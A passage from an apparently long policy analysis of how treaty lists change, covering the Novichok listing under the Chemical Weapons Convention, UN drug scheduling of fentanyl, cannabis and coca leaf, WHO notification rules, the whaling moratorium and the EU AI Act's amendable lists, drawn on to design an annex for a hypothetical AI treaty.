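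1. A member state sends a proposal to the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty. The Director-General has 60 days to evaluate its consequences.
2. The Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states, has 90 days from receiving the proposal to recommend adopting or rejecting it.
3. All members then have 90 days to object. If none does, the recommendation becomes the decision.
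4. If anyone objects, the Conference of the States Parties decides at its next session.
5. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies the members of it.

If nobody objects, a change can take effect about a year after the proposal. It binds every member without ratification, as the Director-General confirmed in OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019). A single objection moves the decision to a meeting, which can still adopt the change by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails.

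### Twenty-seven months from Salisbury to Schedule 1

On 4 March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. In June two residents of nearby Amesbury found a discarded perfume bottle containing the same poison, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents the Soviet Union had developed in secret, and it wasn't on any schedule.

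*Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) reports that Western governments knew about Novichoks by the 1990s but did not try to list them, for fear of exposing intelligence sources and publicising a new class of weapon. A former Soviet chemist published the structures about ten years before the Salisbury attack, and still no government proposed listing them. At the time of the attack, the schedules had not changed since 1997. An AI annex could have the same problem, because a precise description of a new way to misuse a model might teach people how to do it.

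No country formally proposed changing the list until more than seven months after the attack. Kelle, a former OPCW official, recounts in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022) that Guatemala raised the possibility on 4 April. Two weeks later Russia itself suggested that the Director-General draft a change. But only a member state could start the procedure, and neither country submitted a formal proposal. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands did so on 16 October.

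The Council recommended their proposal on 14 January 2019, 90 days later. Russia distanced itself from the decision without blocking it, then objected on 9 April, a few days before the silence period ended. By then it had submitted its own proposal, covering five groups of chemicals. One group was carbamates, which the United States had researched as weapons during the Cold War. The Council rejected Russia's proposal in February, largely because the OPCW's staff had found that one of the five groups did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Burundi objected to the rejection, so both proposals went to the Conference.

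Russia dropped the disputed group in September, and on 27 November 2019 the Conference adopted both proposals by consensus. Russia would probably have lost a vote, which may explain why it settled. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, according to OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019). Without Russia's objection, the joint proposal could have taken effect roughly eight months earlier, in about October 2019.

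Canada took longer still, although it had co-sponsored the proposal. The change took effect for Canada on 5 February 2021 (Government of Canada, 2021). A treaty can set a single date for everyone, but governments may still have to update their own regulations.

The notice period also gave governments time to avoid the new duties. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that members did not have to declare facilities they had dismantled before the listing took effect. In April 2018 Russia had announced that it would demolish the centre at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet scientists, the Novichoks originated. Russia may have had other reasons for the demolition, since it had finished destroying its declared stockpile. But an AI developer with six months' notice could retire a model before having to report on it.

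The delay did less harm than it might have, because Novichok attacks were already illegal. Under the general-purpose criterion in Article II of the Convention, any toxic chemical is a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and held in types and quantities that suit that purpose. The schedules only determine which chemicals governments must declare and open to inspection. The invented AI treaty has no equivalent rule, because Article 5 covers only the risks in Annex 1.

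### Controlling first and assessing later

Under the UN drug conventions, the World Health Organization normally assesses a substance before the Commission on Narcotic Drugs votes on it, but governments can control the substance while they wait. According to the Transnational Institute, a drug policy research group, the 1961 convention requires each government to consider controlling the substance at once, and lets the Commission order all of them to control it pending its final decision.

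The 1971 convention, which covers drugs such as amphetamines and LSD, requires states only to "examine" the possibility of provisional control. An earlier draft made provisional control mandatory, but negotiators dropped that requirement. Under the weaker rule, a drug can remain legal in some countries for the whole assessment, so traffickers can produce it there.

Britain started this procedure in 2014 for mephedrone, a stimulant it had banned at home in 2010. The Commission listed the drug in March 2015. One year is quick for an international decision, but Britain had waited four years after its own ban before turning to the UN.

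Some national lists can be changed faster. The US Drug Enforcement Administration can temporarily put a substance under the strictest controls if it finds an imminent hazard to public safety. On 29 December 2017 it announced that it would do this for all substances closely related to fentanyl, a powerful opioid. The order took effect 39 days later, on 6 February 2018. The agency did not first have to show that each substance was dangerous.

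The order was supposed to last two years, but Congress extended it repeatedly and made the controls permanent in July 2025, more than seven years after the order took effect. Extensions were easy to justify because no politician wanted to be the one who legalised new kinds of fentanyl. A provisional entry on a list of AI risks could last just as long unless it lapsed automatically and only a fresh finding by the panel could renew it.

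### Listing a family instead of a single chemical

The Novichok listing shows why it matters that a list can cover families of chemicals. Two of the new entries each cover chemicals that share a molecular core but have different carbon chains attached, with up to ten carbon atoms per chain. Kelle puts the number of possible structures at about 300 billion, not counting those with ring-shaped attachments. Another entry, which came from Russia's proposal, names a single compound.

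In April 2020 Costanzi and Koblentz recommended listing the whole family around that single compound and a related family that neither proposal had covered. On 20 August, less than eleven weeks after the new entries came into force, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. OPCW (2020) reported that the poison shared structural features with one of the listed families and with the single compound, but was not itself on the list. This description fits the related family Costanzi and Koblentz had wanted to add.

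The broad entries also have drawbacks. Nobody has tested most of the 300 billion structures, and Russia argued that some of those with long chains might not be very toxic. Kelle adds that a chemist can easily tell whether a molecule belongs to a family, but officials who work from lists of names often can't. Software could do the matching for them, though governments would first have to agree on which tools to trust.

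These drawbacks matter more for drugs, because people can go to prison for possessing them. The UN has mostly controlled fentanyl and its variants one at a time. According to a UNODC (1964) bulletin, WHO decided in 1963 to put fentanyl itself under strict control after a notification from Belgium. Chemists can alter the molecule slightly and sell the result until somebody lists the new version. The US order of 2018 instead covered any substance that differed from fentanyl by one or more of five specified changes to its structure. China began controlling fentanyl-related substances as a class in May 2019.

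Far fewer new fentanyl variants turned up in US seizures after the order, as supporters of class listing would expect. But illegal laboratories could still make ordinary fentanyl from uncontrolled ingredients, so the decline is little evidence that overdoses fell. Government scientists also found that some substances in the class had little opioid effect. Researchers complained that the controls made it harder to study the others, including any that might help treat overdoses.

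A definition that covers a broad family of substances can still miss hazards outside it. Nitazenes are potent opioids with a different structure from fentanyl, so the US definition didn't cover them. *Three NPS placed under international control* (2026), a notice from the UN's drugs office (UNODC), reports that the Commission added two nitazenes to Schedule I of the 1961 convention that March. It listed them individually, so related compounds that haven't been tested are left for later meetings.

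A very broad class can take longer to agree on than a narrow one, as happened with the fluorinated chemicals called PFAS. The Stockholm Convention's members have listed four groups of them, in 2009, 2019, 2022 and 2025. In January 2023 five European countries proposed restricting nearly all PFAS in the European Union at once. Their definition covers nearly any substance with at least one fully fluorinated carbon atom, around 10,000 in all. Companies, campaigners and others submitted more than 5,600 comments, many from industries that said they had no substitute, and the EU's scientific committees were still working through the proposal in early 2026.

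A class works best when its members cause harm in the same way, as nerve agents do by blocking the same enzyme. PFAS share a type of chemical bond but include gases, liquids and solid plastics, and manufacturers of the plastics argue that their products are much less hazardous than other PFAS. "Multi-agent risk" may resemble PFAS more than nerve agents, because price-fixing by AI agents and a chain of software failures have little in common except that several agents take part.

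### Replacing the list with four questions

WHO's International Health Regulations bind almost every country. The 1969 version required governments to report a short list of diseases, which had shrunk to cholera, plague and yellow fever by 1981. When SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease, appeared in southern China in November 2002, the Regulations did not oblige China to report it, because it wasn't on the list. WHO received its first official report in February 2003.

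Governments had already begun revising the Regulations in 1995. They adopted the new version in 2005, and it took effect in June 2007. It applies to any event that might become an international emergency, whatever the cause, and its Annex 2 gives governments four questions to ask about such an event:

- Is its impact on public health serious?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
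- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the four questions is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. An unexplained cluster of severe pneumonia would normally qualify on the first two questions, before anyone had identified the cause. The rules still use lists as well. Governments must always report smallpox, SARS, polio caused by the wild virus and human influenza of a new subtype, and must always put certain other diseases, including Ebola and cholera, through the four questions.

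After a notification, WHO's Director-General hears from a committee of experts and decides whether to declare an emergency. Member states do not vote. Directors-General declared eight emergencies between 2009 and 2024. The declaration for the H1N1 influenza pandemic came on 25 April 2009, a week after the United States had notified WHO of its first cases.

The response to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa went much worse. Guinea notified WHO in March 2014, about three months after the first known case, and the Director-General did not declare an emergency until 8 August. The Associated Press later obtained internal emails showing that WHO officials had worried about angering the affected countries and damaging their economies.

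WHO's office in China learned of the COVID-19 outbreak on 31 December 2019 from a notice on a Wuhan health authority's website, not from a formal notification. WHO asked for verification the next day and got a reply on 3 January. Its expert committee was divided when it met on 22 and 23 January, and WHO declared an emergency on 30 January. In 2021, an independent review panel concluded that WHO could have done so at the committee's first meeting. The panel also called February 2020 a lost month, because many governments did little even after the declaration.

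A government has good reason to answer the questions slowly. South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus promptly in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. The test also relies on words such as "serious" and "significant", which are vague enough for an official who would prefer not to report to justify that choice. WHO can follow up press reports and other unofficial sources, but it can't punish a government that doesn't report.

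Governments amended the Regulations in June 2024, and the amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 for every country that had not rejected them. The United States rejected them in July 2025. The amendments create a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for diseases that threaten to overwhelm health systems in many countries, and set up a committee to help governments carry out the rules. Governments did not adopt the lower, earlier level of warning that reviewers had suggested, and the amendments add no penalty for late notification, so they probably won't do much to make governments report sooner.

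### What made the fast cases fast

| Case | Start of the count | End of the count | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | United States notifies WHO, 18 April 2009 | WHO declares an emergency, 25 April 2009 | 7 days |
| COVID-19 | WHO learns of the outbreak, 31 December 2019 | WHO declares an emergency, 30 January 2020 | 30 days |
| Fentanyl-related substances (US) | Agency announces its plan, 29 December 2017 | Temporary order takes effect, 6 February 2018 | 39 days |
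| Ebola in West Africa | Guinea notifies WHO, March 2014 | WHO declares an emergency, 8 August 2014 | About 4.5 months |
| Novichok agents | Joint proposal, 16 October 2018 | Listing takes effect, 7 June 2020 | Nearly 20 months |
| Medium-chain paraffins | Proposal, April 2021 | Conference agrees to list them, May 2025 | 4 years 1 month |
| PFAS (EU) | Proposal, January 2023 | Undecided in early 2026 | More than 3 years |

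These times are not strictly comparable. A WHO declaration leads to recommendations that governments can ignore, while a Schedule 1 listing brings inspections. Most of the counts also start from a report or proposal, which may come long after the hazard appeared. The Novichok listing took 27 months, counted from the Salisbury attack.

In the three fastest cases, a single official or agency could act without a vote among governments. Governments probably accept this power at WHO because a declaration places few legal obligations on them, and Congress could accept it at the drug agency because the order was supposed to expire. Neither would likely let one official impose permanent and expensive duties. The declaration for Ebola took longer than the one for H1N1 under the same rules, which suggests that the power to act quickly is not enough when the person holding it expects political trouble.

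More than seven months passed before any government proposed listing the Novichok agents. The procedure took another 13 months, and the notice period took most of the remaining time before the listing took effect. The OPCW had confirmed the identity of the Salisbury poison by 12 April 2018. If its Director-General could have proposed the listing that day, the process would have started six months earlier, saving almost as much time as Russia's objection added. The process for an AI annex would start earlier in the same way if its panel could propose entries.

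## Is it harder to take something off a list than to put it on?

In March 2026, the Commission on Narcotic Drugs listed two nitazenes under the 1961 drug convention, less than five months after WHO's experts advised it to. Cannabis spent 59 years in the convention's strictest schedule before the Commission took it out in 2020, by a margin of two votes. Both decisions needed only a simple majority, so the voting rule can't explain the difference.

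### How the drug conventions change their schedules

Almost every country belongs to both the 1961 and 1971 conventions. The 1961 convention covers opioids, cocaine and cannabis. Each convention has four schedules with different levels of control. A member state or WHO can ask for a change by notifying the UN Secretary-General. WHO's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence assesses the evidence, WHO makes a recommendation, and the Commission decides. The Commission has 53 member states, but its decisions also bind countries without a seat.

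The United Nations (2013) edition of the 1961 convention and the United Nations' *1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances* (1971) set different rules for this.

| | 1961 convention | 1971 convention |
|---|---|---|
| What WHO must find | Abuse and harm similar to those of a drug in Schedule I or II, or that the substance is "convertible" into such a drug | Dependence and specified effects on the nervous system, or similarity to a listed drug; also evidence of a public health and social problem, present or likely |
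| How far WHO's advice binds | The Commission acts "in accordance with" the recommendation | WHO's findings are "determinative as to medical and scientific matters", but the Commission may weigh economic, social, legal and other factors |
| Majority | More than half of the votes cast | Two-thirds of all members, or 36 of 53 |
| Takes effect | When a country receives notice | 180 days after notice |
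| Opt-out | None | Partial, and only when a drug is added or moved to stricter control |

Under the 1961 convention, the Commission must accept or reject a WHO recommendation as a whole, according to the review guidelines in WHO (2009). The one exception is that it may choose Schedule I alone when WHO recommends both Schedule I and the stricter Schedule IV. In principle, the Commission should accept WHO's medical findings and reject a recommendation only for other reasons, such as social or administrative ones.

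On paper, removing a drug is as easy as adding one. Neither drug convention has anything like the CITES rule that a species must spend time in Appendix II before it leaves the lists. Removal ought to be easier in one respect, because both conventions let countries keep stricter rules than the treaty requires. A government that loses a vote on removal can keep banning the drug at home, but one that loses a vote on an addition has to enforce the new controls.

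The imbalance comes earlier, in how reviews begin. WHO's guidelines provide for a full review when a country or the Commission asks for one, when a preliminary review recommends it, or when WHO learns of a dangerous, secretly manufactured drug with no medical use. They do not provide for a review after a set period. Some drugs on the schedules have never had a review, although the expert committee recommended periodic reassessment in 1982. When WHO's staff proposed the current guidelines in 2009, they told its Executive Board that they did not expect the changes to lead to any removals.

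New drugs get far more attention. UNODC runs an early warning system for them, and its laboratory chief told the Commission in December 2025 that the number of new substances had risen from 254 in 2013 to over 1,400. CND Blog's *Reconvened 68th Session CND* (2025), notes on the meeting, records that the Commission had controlled 89 of them on WHO's advice in that time.

### Cannabis and Schedule IV

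The governments that wrote the 1961 convention put cannabis in Schedule IV, alongside heroin. Boister recounts in *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* that an earlier draft would have banned a few drugs absolutely. Most delegates thought the drugs had some medical and scientific uses, so they created Schedule IV instead. Its drugs are also in Schedule I, but extra rules apply to them. A government must take whatever special measures it thinks necessary, and must ban the drug, except for research, only if it judges a ban the best way to protect public health.

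A drug belongs in Schedule IV if it is particularly liable to abuse and harm and has no substantial medical advantages to offset this. In 1952 a WHO committee called cannabis preparations practically obsolete in medicine. WHO did not formally review cannabis itself until 2018, after its expert committee had recommended preliminary reviews of the plant and its components. By then several countries had approved medicines made from cannabis.

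The expert committee finished the full review in November 2018, and WHO sent the Commission eight recommendations in January 2019. The Commission put off the matter that March, partly because some members objected, according to Health Policy Watch's *UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs approves WHO recommendation*. A year later it postponed the vote to December 2020, citing the recommendations' complexity in the Commission on Narcotic Drugs' *2020 CND Decision 63-14* (2020). Meanwhile, it held meetings that drew more than 600 experts from over 100 countries, according to UNODC's *CND votes on recommendations for cannabis and cannabis-related substances* (2020).

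The Commission on Narcotic Drugs (2021) published the results of its votes of 2 December 2020. THC is the main intoxicating compound in cannabis, dronabinol is a form of THC, and cannabidiol is a non-intoxicating compound.

| WHO's recommendation | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take cannabis and cannabis resin out of Schedule IV, leaving them in Schedule I | 27 | 25 | 1 | Adopted |
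| Add dronabinol to Schedule I of the 1961 convention | 23 | 28 | 2 | Rejected |
| Delete "extracts and tinctures" of cannabis from Schedule I | 24 | 27 | 2 | Rejected |
| Add a footnote freeing cannabidiol products with at most 0.2% THC from control | 6 | 43 | 4 | Rejected |
| Put certain medicines containing THC in the lighter Schedule III | | | | Rejected by consensus |

The other three recommendations depended on the dronabinol proposal and failed with it. If one country had switched from yes to no on the first vote, the result would have been a tie and cannabis would have stayed in Schedule IV. If the 1971 convention's majority requirement had applied, the cannabis proposal would have fallen nine votes short.

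These votes are weaker evidence of a bias against removal than they appear. Members also rejected the proposal to move dronabinol from the 1971 convention to the 1961 one, which is generally stricter. Deleting "extracts and tinctures" would have changed little, because preparations of a listed drug normally fall under the same controls as the drug. The United States did not want cannabidiol controlled, but voted against the footnote because it thought the wording would create legal confusion. Members seem to have been reluctant to change the cannabis entries in either direction. That is still a problem for a list that should follow the evidence, since the Commission adopted only one in eight of the recommendations WHO made after reviewing it.

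The decision to remove cannabis from Schedule IV had little legal effect because cannabis remains in Schedule I. Global Initiative's *Cannabis re-classification confirmed in knife-edge vote* calls the change technical and incremental, but politically significant. The change may matter more for research, since Health Policy Watch reports that the Schedule IV listing had held back medical studies.

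### Coca leaf stays for a new reason

Andean peoples have long chewed coca leaves and drunk them as tea. Cocaine makes up about 0.1% to 1% of the dried leaf in cultivated plants. WHO's experts concluded in the early 1950s that chewing coca was a form of addiction, and governments then put the leaf in Schedule I. A preliminary review in 1992 found that the leaf belonged there because cocaine is easy to extract from it. The next review began only after Bolivia formally requested one in 2023, with Colombia's support.

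Four research teams collected the evidence for the new review of coca leaf. WHO's *Feuille de coca* (2025) summarizes it as showing low toxicity, little evidence of dependence and possible therapeutic effects. FDA's *International Drug Scheduling* (2026), a notice from the US drug regulator that reprints the expert committee's reasoning, adds that no one has documented a fatal overdose from traditional use. In a study of more than 1,300 people who had chewed coca, 2.3% met the criteria for dependence.

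The expert committee nonetheless recommended in October 2025 that coca leaf stay in Schedule I. It accepted that traditional use does not appear to pose a particularly serious risk to public health. Its legal ground was that the leaf is convertible into cocaine, which under the guidelines means that an illegal manufacturer could practicably and profitably turn it into a controlled drug. By the committee's figures, making a kilogram of cocaine takes roughly 800 kilograms of fresh leaves. The committee also pointed to a 34% rise in world cocaine production in 2023 and feared that loosening controls could make things worse.

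The Commission did not vote on coca because it votes on changes, and WHO had recommended none (WHO, 2026). Colombia told the Commission that the treatment of coca was neither fair nor consistent with the criteria applied to other substances, but had no proposal to vote for.

Jelsma and Walsh make the fullest case against the outcome in *Coca Chronicles*. Both work for organisations that want drug policy reform. They argue that "convertible" refers to chemicals whose molecules can be changed into a drug, whereas cocaine is already in the leaf and only has to be extracted. The committee had never used this ground to recommend listing any other plant it reviewed. They also point out that the 1961 convention controls coca cultivation separately, so those controls would remain if the leaf were taken off the list. They calculate that someone would need about 700,000 coca tea bags, costing almost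 $90,000 in Colombia, to extract a kilogram of cocaine that sells wholesale in Europe for around $20,000.

The tea-bag calculation is persuasive about retail products but has little bearing on exports of bulk leaves, which would be much cheaper. On the legal point, WHO's governing assembly decided in 1954 that a substance counts as convertible when there is doubt. That rule favours the committee's reading, although the committee didn't cite it in its reasons. The treaty text supports Jelsma and Walsh on cultivation.

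Whoever is right about the word, the committee kept coca leaf in Schedule I on a different ground from the one governments relied on in 1961. The evidence for the original finding of addiction had largely collapsed, but coca leaf met another test. Jelsma and Walsh add that WHO chose 14 experts for the final meeting and excluded anyone from the Andean region or with experience of coca, for fear that they would have preconceived opinions. The United States, France and Peru had publicly opposed removal beforehand. Political pressure may well have influenced the result, but the committee's concern about cocaine production could also have led independent experts to keep the listing.

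### The whaling moratorium and its missed deadline

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) sets whale catch limits in a Schedule attached to its 1946 treaty. Changing the Schedule takes three-quarters of the votes cast, and a member that objects in time can opt out. In 1982 members voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set every commercial limit to zero. The IWC's *The 'moratorium'* attributes the decision partly to scientific uncertainty, which made it hard to agree on limits, and partly to differing attitudes to whaling itself.

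In the IWC's *Amendments to the Schedule*, the zero limits apply to the 1985/86 and 1986 seasons "and thereafter". The IWC also promised a comprehensive assessment by 1990 at the latest, after which it would consider other limits. The text did not specify what would happen if members failed to agree on them, so the zero limits continued.

The scientists finished their part of the work, but late. They designed the Revised Management Procedure, a method for calculating safe catches of baleen whales, which filter their food from the water. The method uses only past catches and estimates of current numbers, including their margins of error. A less certain estimate produces a lower catch limit, and the limit is zero if a stock appears to be below 54% of its original size. The scientists tested the method on whale populations simulated over 100 years, including cases in which the data were badly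 wrong.

The IWC's *Resolution 1994-5* (1994) records that members accepted the draft specification in 1992. They declined to adopt the finished method in 1993, and the chair of the scientific committee resigned in protest, but they accepted it in 1994. The IWC (1999) described the method as accepted and endorsed, but members would not use it to set catch limits until they had also agreed on a Revised Management Scheme, a wider package that included inspectors and observers on ships. The IWC's *Report of the Revised Management Scheme Working Group* (2005) shows that members were still trying to complete the package 15 years after the original deadline.

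A compromise proposed in 2010 would have allowed some commercial catches for a limited period, but IWC members did not adopt it. The IWC (2010) named catch limits and international trade as the hardest points. Norway, which had objected to the moratorium, uses a version of the scientists' method to set its own quotas. Japan left the IWC in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

The demand for inspectors was well founded. In the 1990s Russian scientists revealed that Soviet fleets had killed far more whales than they reported, and a method that relies on catch records would give unreliable results if those records were false. But better inspection would not have satisfied every member. In *The International Whaling Commission*, the UK Government opposes all whaling except limited hunting by indigenous communities for their own subsistence, and no estimate of whale numbers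 could change a vote cast on that basis.

The moratorium was also very hard to adopt. Members rejected 28 proposals for a moratorium between 1972 and 1982. The three-quarters rule lets just over a quarter of the votes protect whatever is already in the Schedule, so it protected whaling before 1982 and the ban afterwards.

### Why entries outlast their evidence

Supermajorities therefore explain part of the whaling case, but not the drug cases under the 1961 convention. A more general reason is that nobody has the job of proposing removals. Coca leaf had its full review 31 years after its preliminary one, and cannabis had its first review after 57 years. Police forces and laboratories report new drugs as part of their ordinary work, whereas a government that wants an old entry reviewed has to make a diplomatic effort. Bolivia did so because coca matters a great deal to its people, but most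 entries have no government pushing for a review.

Decision makers also risk more blame for wrongly removing a substance than for wrongly keeping it. If the Commission took coca leaf off the schedules and cocaine production rose, governments that had voted for removal would get the blame, even if production would have risen anyway. If the Commission keeps coca leaf there unnecessarily, it harms farmers, Andean migrants in Europe who risk prosecution for bringing coca products home, and researchers. These groups are spread out and mostly have no say.

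Controls can also prevent people from collecting the evidence that would justify loosening them. WHO's experts said research did not yet provide a robust basis for the therapeutic use of coca leaf, but the plant's legal status makes trials difficult, so few laboratories study it. The same problem affected cannabis under Schedule IV. This obstacle probably isn't decisive for coca, because the researchers found enough to reject the original claims about harm, but it helps explain why old entries rarely face strong contrary evidence.

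Entries also acquire symbolic meaning, and evidence has little effect on an entry kept to express a moral view. Taking cannabis out of Schedule IV relieved governments of few duties, yet 25 of them voted against it, probably because they thought the public would take it to mean that cannabis was safe. The whaling moratorium began at least partly as a response to scientific uncertainty, but many governments came to see it as a statement that killing whales is wrong.

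The evidence is weakest for the idea that groups that benefit from a listing keep it in place. Jelsma and Walsh say that officials in Vienna, where the UN drug bodies are based, wanted to avoid a controversy over coca, and that representatives of those bodies attended the expert committee's meeting as observers. Agencies that enforce a list have a reason to defend it, but neither that reason nor the observers' presence shows that the observers changed the committee's mind. Interested groups can also oppose a listing, as companies that now sell legal cannabis do.

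Jelsma and Walsh say that a recommendation to delete coca leaf altogether would have been the first of its kind since the 1961 convention took effect. None of this proves that the schedules contain many mistakes, since they consist largely of potent opioids and a correct list would have few removals too. A low removal rate is worrying only when nobody regularly checks the entries, as is the case with the schedules.

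### When caution about removal is right

There is a good argument for demanding more evidence to remove an entry than to keep it. Suppose that wrongly removing an entry would do 20 times as much harm as wrongly keeping it. Removing it then makes sense only if the chance that removal is safe exceeds 20 in 21, or about 95%. If the two mistakes would do equal harm, a chance above 50% is enough.

Whales fit the first description. The largest species breed slowly, fleets reduced some stocks to a few percent of their original size, and an extinct population can't come back. Whaling companies that wait another ten years lose money but can start again. It was reasonable to demand strong proof in 1990, and even more so after the Soviet deception came to light.

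The argument is much weaker for cannabis in Schedule IV. Schedule I still applied after the removal, every government could keep its own ban, and the Commission could have reversed its decision. Coca leaf is somewhere between the two. Governments could restore the listing, but by then farmers might depend on legal exports, and ending them would be painful.

Keeping an entry can also cause irreversible harm. People serve prison sentences under drug laws, and patients die without treatments that researchers might have found. A fair comparison has to include these harms, and the drug conventions' preambles recognise that controls should not unduly restrict medical use.

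Caution can justify a high standard of proof for removing an entry, but it can't justify never reviewing one, because someone has to examine the evidence to know whether the entry meets that standard. In the invented AI treaty, dropping a duty to test whether models could help with biological weapons would resemble the whale case, since a developer that published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, could not take them back. Dropping a duty to file a particular report would be more like the cannabis case, because the states could reinstate it.

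### Three ways to loosen a sticky list

The simplest remedy is a fixed date for reviewing each entry, so that nobody has to sponsor the review. The moratorium's 1990 deadline prompted years of serious scientific work and gave members a usable method, but it did not produce a decision. Coca leaf, which had no deadline, went three decades without a proper review. The Montreal Protocol's regular reviews have a better record, though most of the adjustments that followed them tightened controls, and the members broadly agreed on the aim.

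Reviews also need funding. In March 2025 the drugs Commission decided to set up an independent panel of 19 experts to examine the whole control system. CND Blog reports that the secretariat estimated that three meetings, with reports in six languages, would cost about $900,000. Governments had pledged around $487,000 by December, enough for two meetings in English. Colombia, one of the donors, complained that delays in choosing the members were holding up the panel's work.

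An expiry date goes further because an entry lapses unless someone acts to renew it. The best evidence is the end dates on the Stockholm Convention's exemptions, but those dates remove permissions, and governments are usually more comfortable with that than with letting controls lapse. The temporary US order on fentanyl-related substances is a closer test. Its expiry date forced Congress to vote but did not loosen any controls.

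An expiry date can also let a minority end a rule by blocking its renewal. If the moratorium had lapsed in 1990 unless three-quarters of members renewed it, the whaling nations could probably have ended it this way. The new method for setting catch limits was not ready, so limits would have returned to the old one, which members already considered deficient. Lawmakers who set an expiry date should therefore also decide what rule applies after it passes.

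Lower tiers let governments loosen control without declaring a hazard safe. On the same day in 2020, 27 members voted to move cannabis down to Schedule I alone, but only six voted to free low-THC cannabidiol products from control altogether. Part of that gap was due to disputed wording in the footnote that would have exempted those products. CITES members accepted exports of Kazakhstan's saiga under extra safeguards while keeping the species in Appendix II. The cases are few, but lower tiers are the only one of the three remedies with examples of governments actually loosening a contested entry.

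The drug treaties have no suitable tier for coca leaf. Jelsma and Walsh note that Schedule I does not distinguish drugs that harm people from substances that matter only as raw material for such drugs. The 1988 convention against drug trafficking has separate tables, with lighter controls, for chemicals used to make drugs. A similar tier for plants might have let the committee act on its concern about cocaine without keeping coca tea under the same rules as opium, the raw material for heroin. Part B of the invented AI treaty, for risks that developers need only monitor, could serve as such a tier. If states moved multi-agent risk there from Part A, developers would no longer have to pay for the full tests but would still report incidents, and those reports could justify moving it back.

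## Which lists of AI risks exist in law, and who can change them?

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans some uses of AI, strictly regulates others, and sets tests for identifying the most powerful models. EU institutions can change some of the Act's lists in a few months without passing a new law. They can't change the list of bans that way, though it was the first to need a new entry. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have written definitions of catastrophic AI risk into their statutes.

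| List | What it decides | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | Which uses of AI are banned | Parliament and Council, by new legislation |
| Area headings in Annex III | Which parts of life the list of high-risk uses can cover | Parliament and Council, by new legislation |
| Uses under those headings | Which AI systems need strict checks | The Commission, by delegated act |
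| Compute threshold (Article 51) and criteria in Annex XIII | Which models count as posing systemic risk | The Commission, by delegated act |
| Named risks in the Code of Practice | Which systemic risks signatories must always assess | The Code's drafters; the Commission judges whether the Code is adequate |

### Bans and high-risk uses

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans practices such as harmful manipulation and unfair scoring of people. The Act has no written criteria for adding a ban, so the European Commission inferred some from the Act's purpose in its first review of the lists, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). The Commission looks for practices that undermine EU values or fundamental rights, are missing from Article 5, and have not been dealt with by other EU laws.

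Annex III covers eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and migration, and lists specific uses under each, such as software that scans job applications. The European Commission can add, modify or remove a use, but a new use has to fall within one of the eight areas. Article 112 requires the Commission to consider by August 2028, and every four years after that, whether the Act needs new areas. Parliament and Council would have to legislate to create one.

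Under Article 7 of the EU's AI Act, a use can be added to Annex III only if it poses a risk at least equal to that of the uses already listed. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the text by the law firm Osborne Clarke. In the terms used earlier, Annex III therefore has a risk test, not a hazard test.

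The Commission must weigh eleven factors, none of which has a numerical threshold or weight. They include how widely the system is used, how much people depend on its results, whether those results can easily be reversed, and whether other EU laws already control the risk. Evidence of harm can include documented allegations made to national authorities, which is much weaker evidence than the objectors on the Stockholm committee wanted for brominated dioxins.

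The Act also doesn't specify which existing entry a new use must match. Almost any serious use would qualify if it only had to match the least risky entry, and almost none would if it had to match the riskiest. In its review, the Commission compared AI cameras that detect traffic offences with the law-enforcement uses in Annex III and found them less intrusive. Comparing uses within the same area is a sensible reading of the Act, but a later Commission could choose another.

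One of the eleven factors is the system's benefit to individuals or society, so the Commission could leave a system off the list because it is useful, even if it is as dangerous as one already there. The Stockholm committee handles this better by deciding whether a chemical is harmful before it considers what a ban would cost.

The test for removing a use is stricter. The use must no longer pose any significant risk, and deleting it must not reduce the overall protection people have under EU law. A use that still poses a significant risk has to stay, even if its risk is lower than that of everything else in Annex III. The second condition is harder to meet, because any useful entry adds some protection. It probably limits removals to uses that have become harmless or that another law now covers.

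### A delegated act, step by step

Some organisations want Annex III to include AI systems used in debt collection, and the Commission is monitoring them. If it decided to list them, it would follow these steps:

1. The Commission drafts the change and consults experts from the member states. Parliament and Council receive the documents at the same time, and their own experts can attend the meetings.
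2. The Commission adopts the act and notifies Parliament and Council.
3. Parliament and Council have three months to object. Either can extend the period by another three months.
4. If neither objects, the change takes effect. It can take effect sooner if both tell the Commission that they won't object.

These periods come from the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the Act that July. Under the EU's founding treaties, Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority, which is a large majority weighted by population. Each can only accept or reject the act under review as a whole.

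This silence procedure is much harder to interrupt than the Chemical Weapons Convention's, in which a single country's objection sends a proposal to the Conference. No EU member state can block a delegated act alone or opt out of it, which makes the procedure a hard majority in Bélanger and Morin's terms.

Governments accept this delegation partly because they can take the power back. Parliament or Council can revoke the Commission's power to change the list at any time, although acts already in force remain valid. The power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless either institution objects at least three months before the period ends. If it expires, existing entries stay on the list until someone removes them.

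Governments, experts and campaigners can urge the Commission to list something, but only the Commission can decide to draft an act. It also judges the evidence itself. In the treaties, different bodies usually do these jobs.

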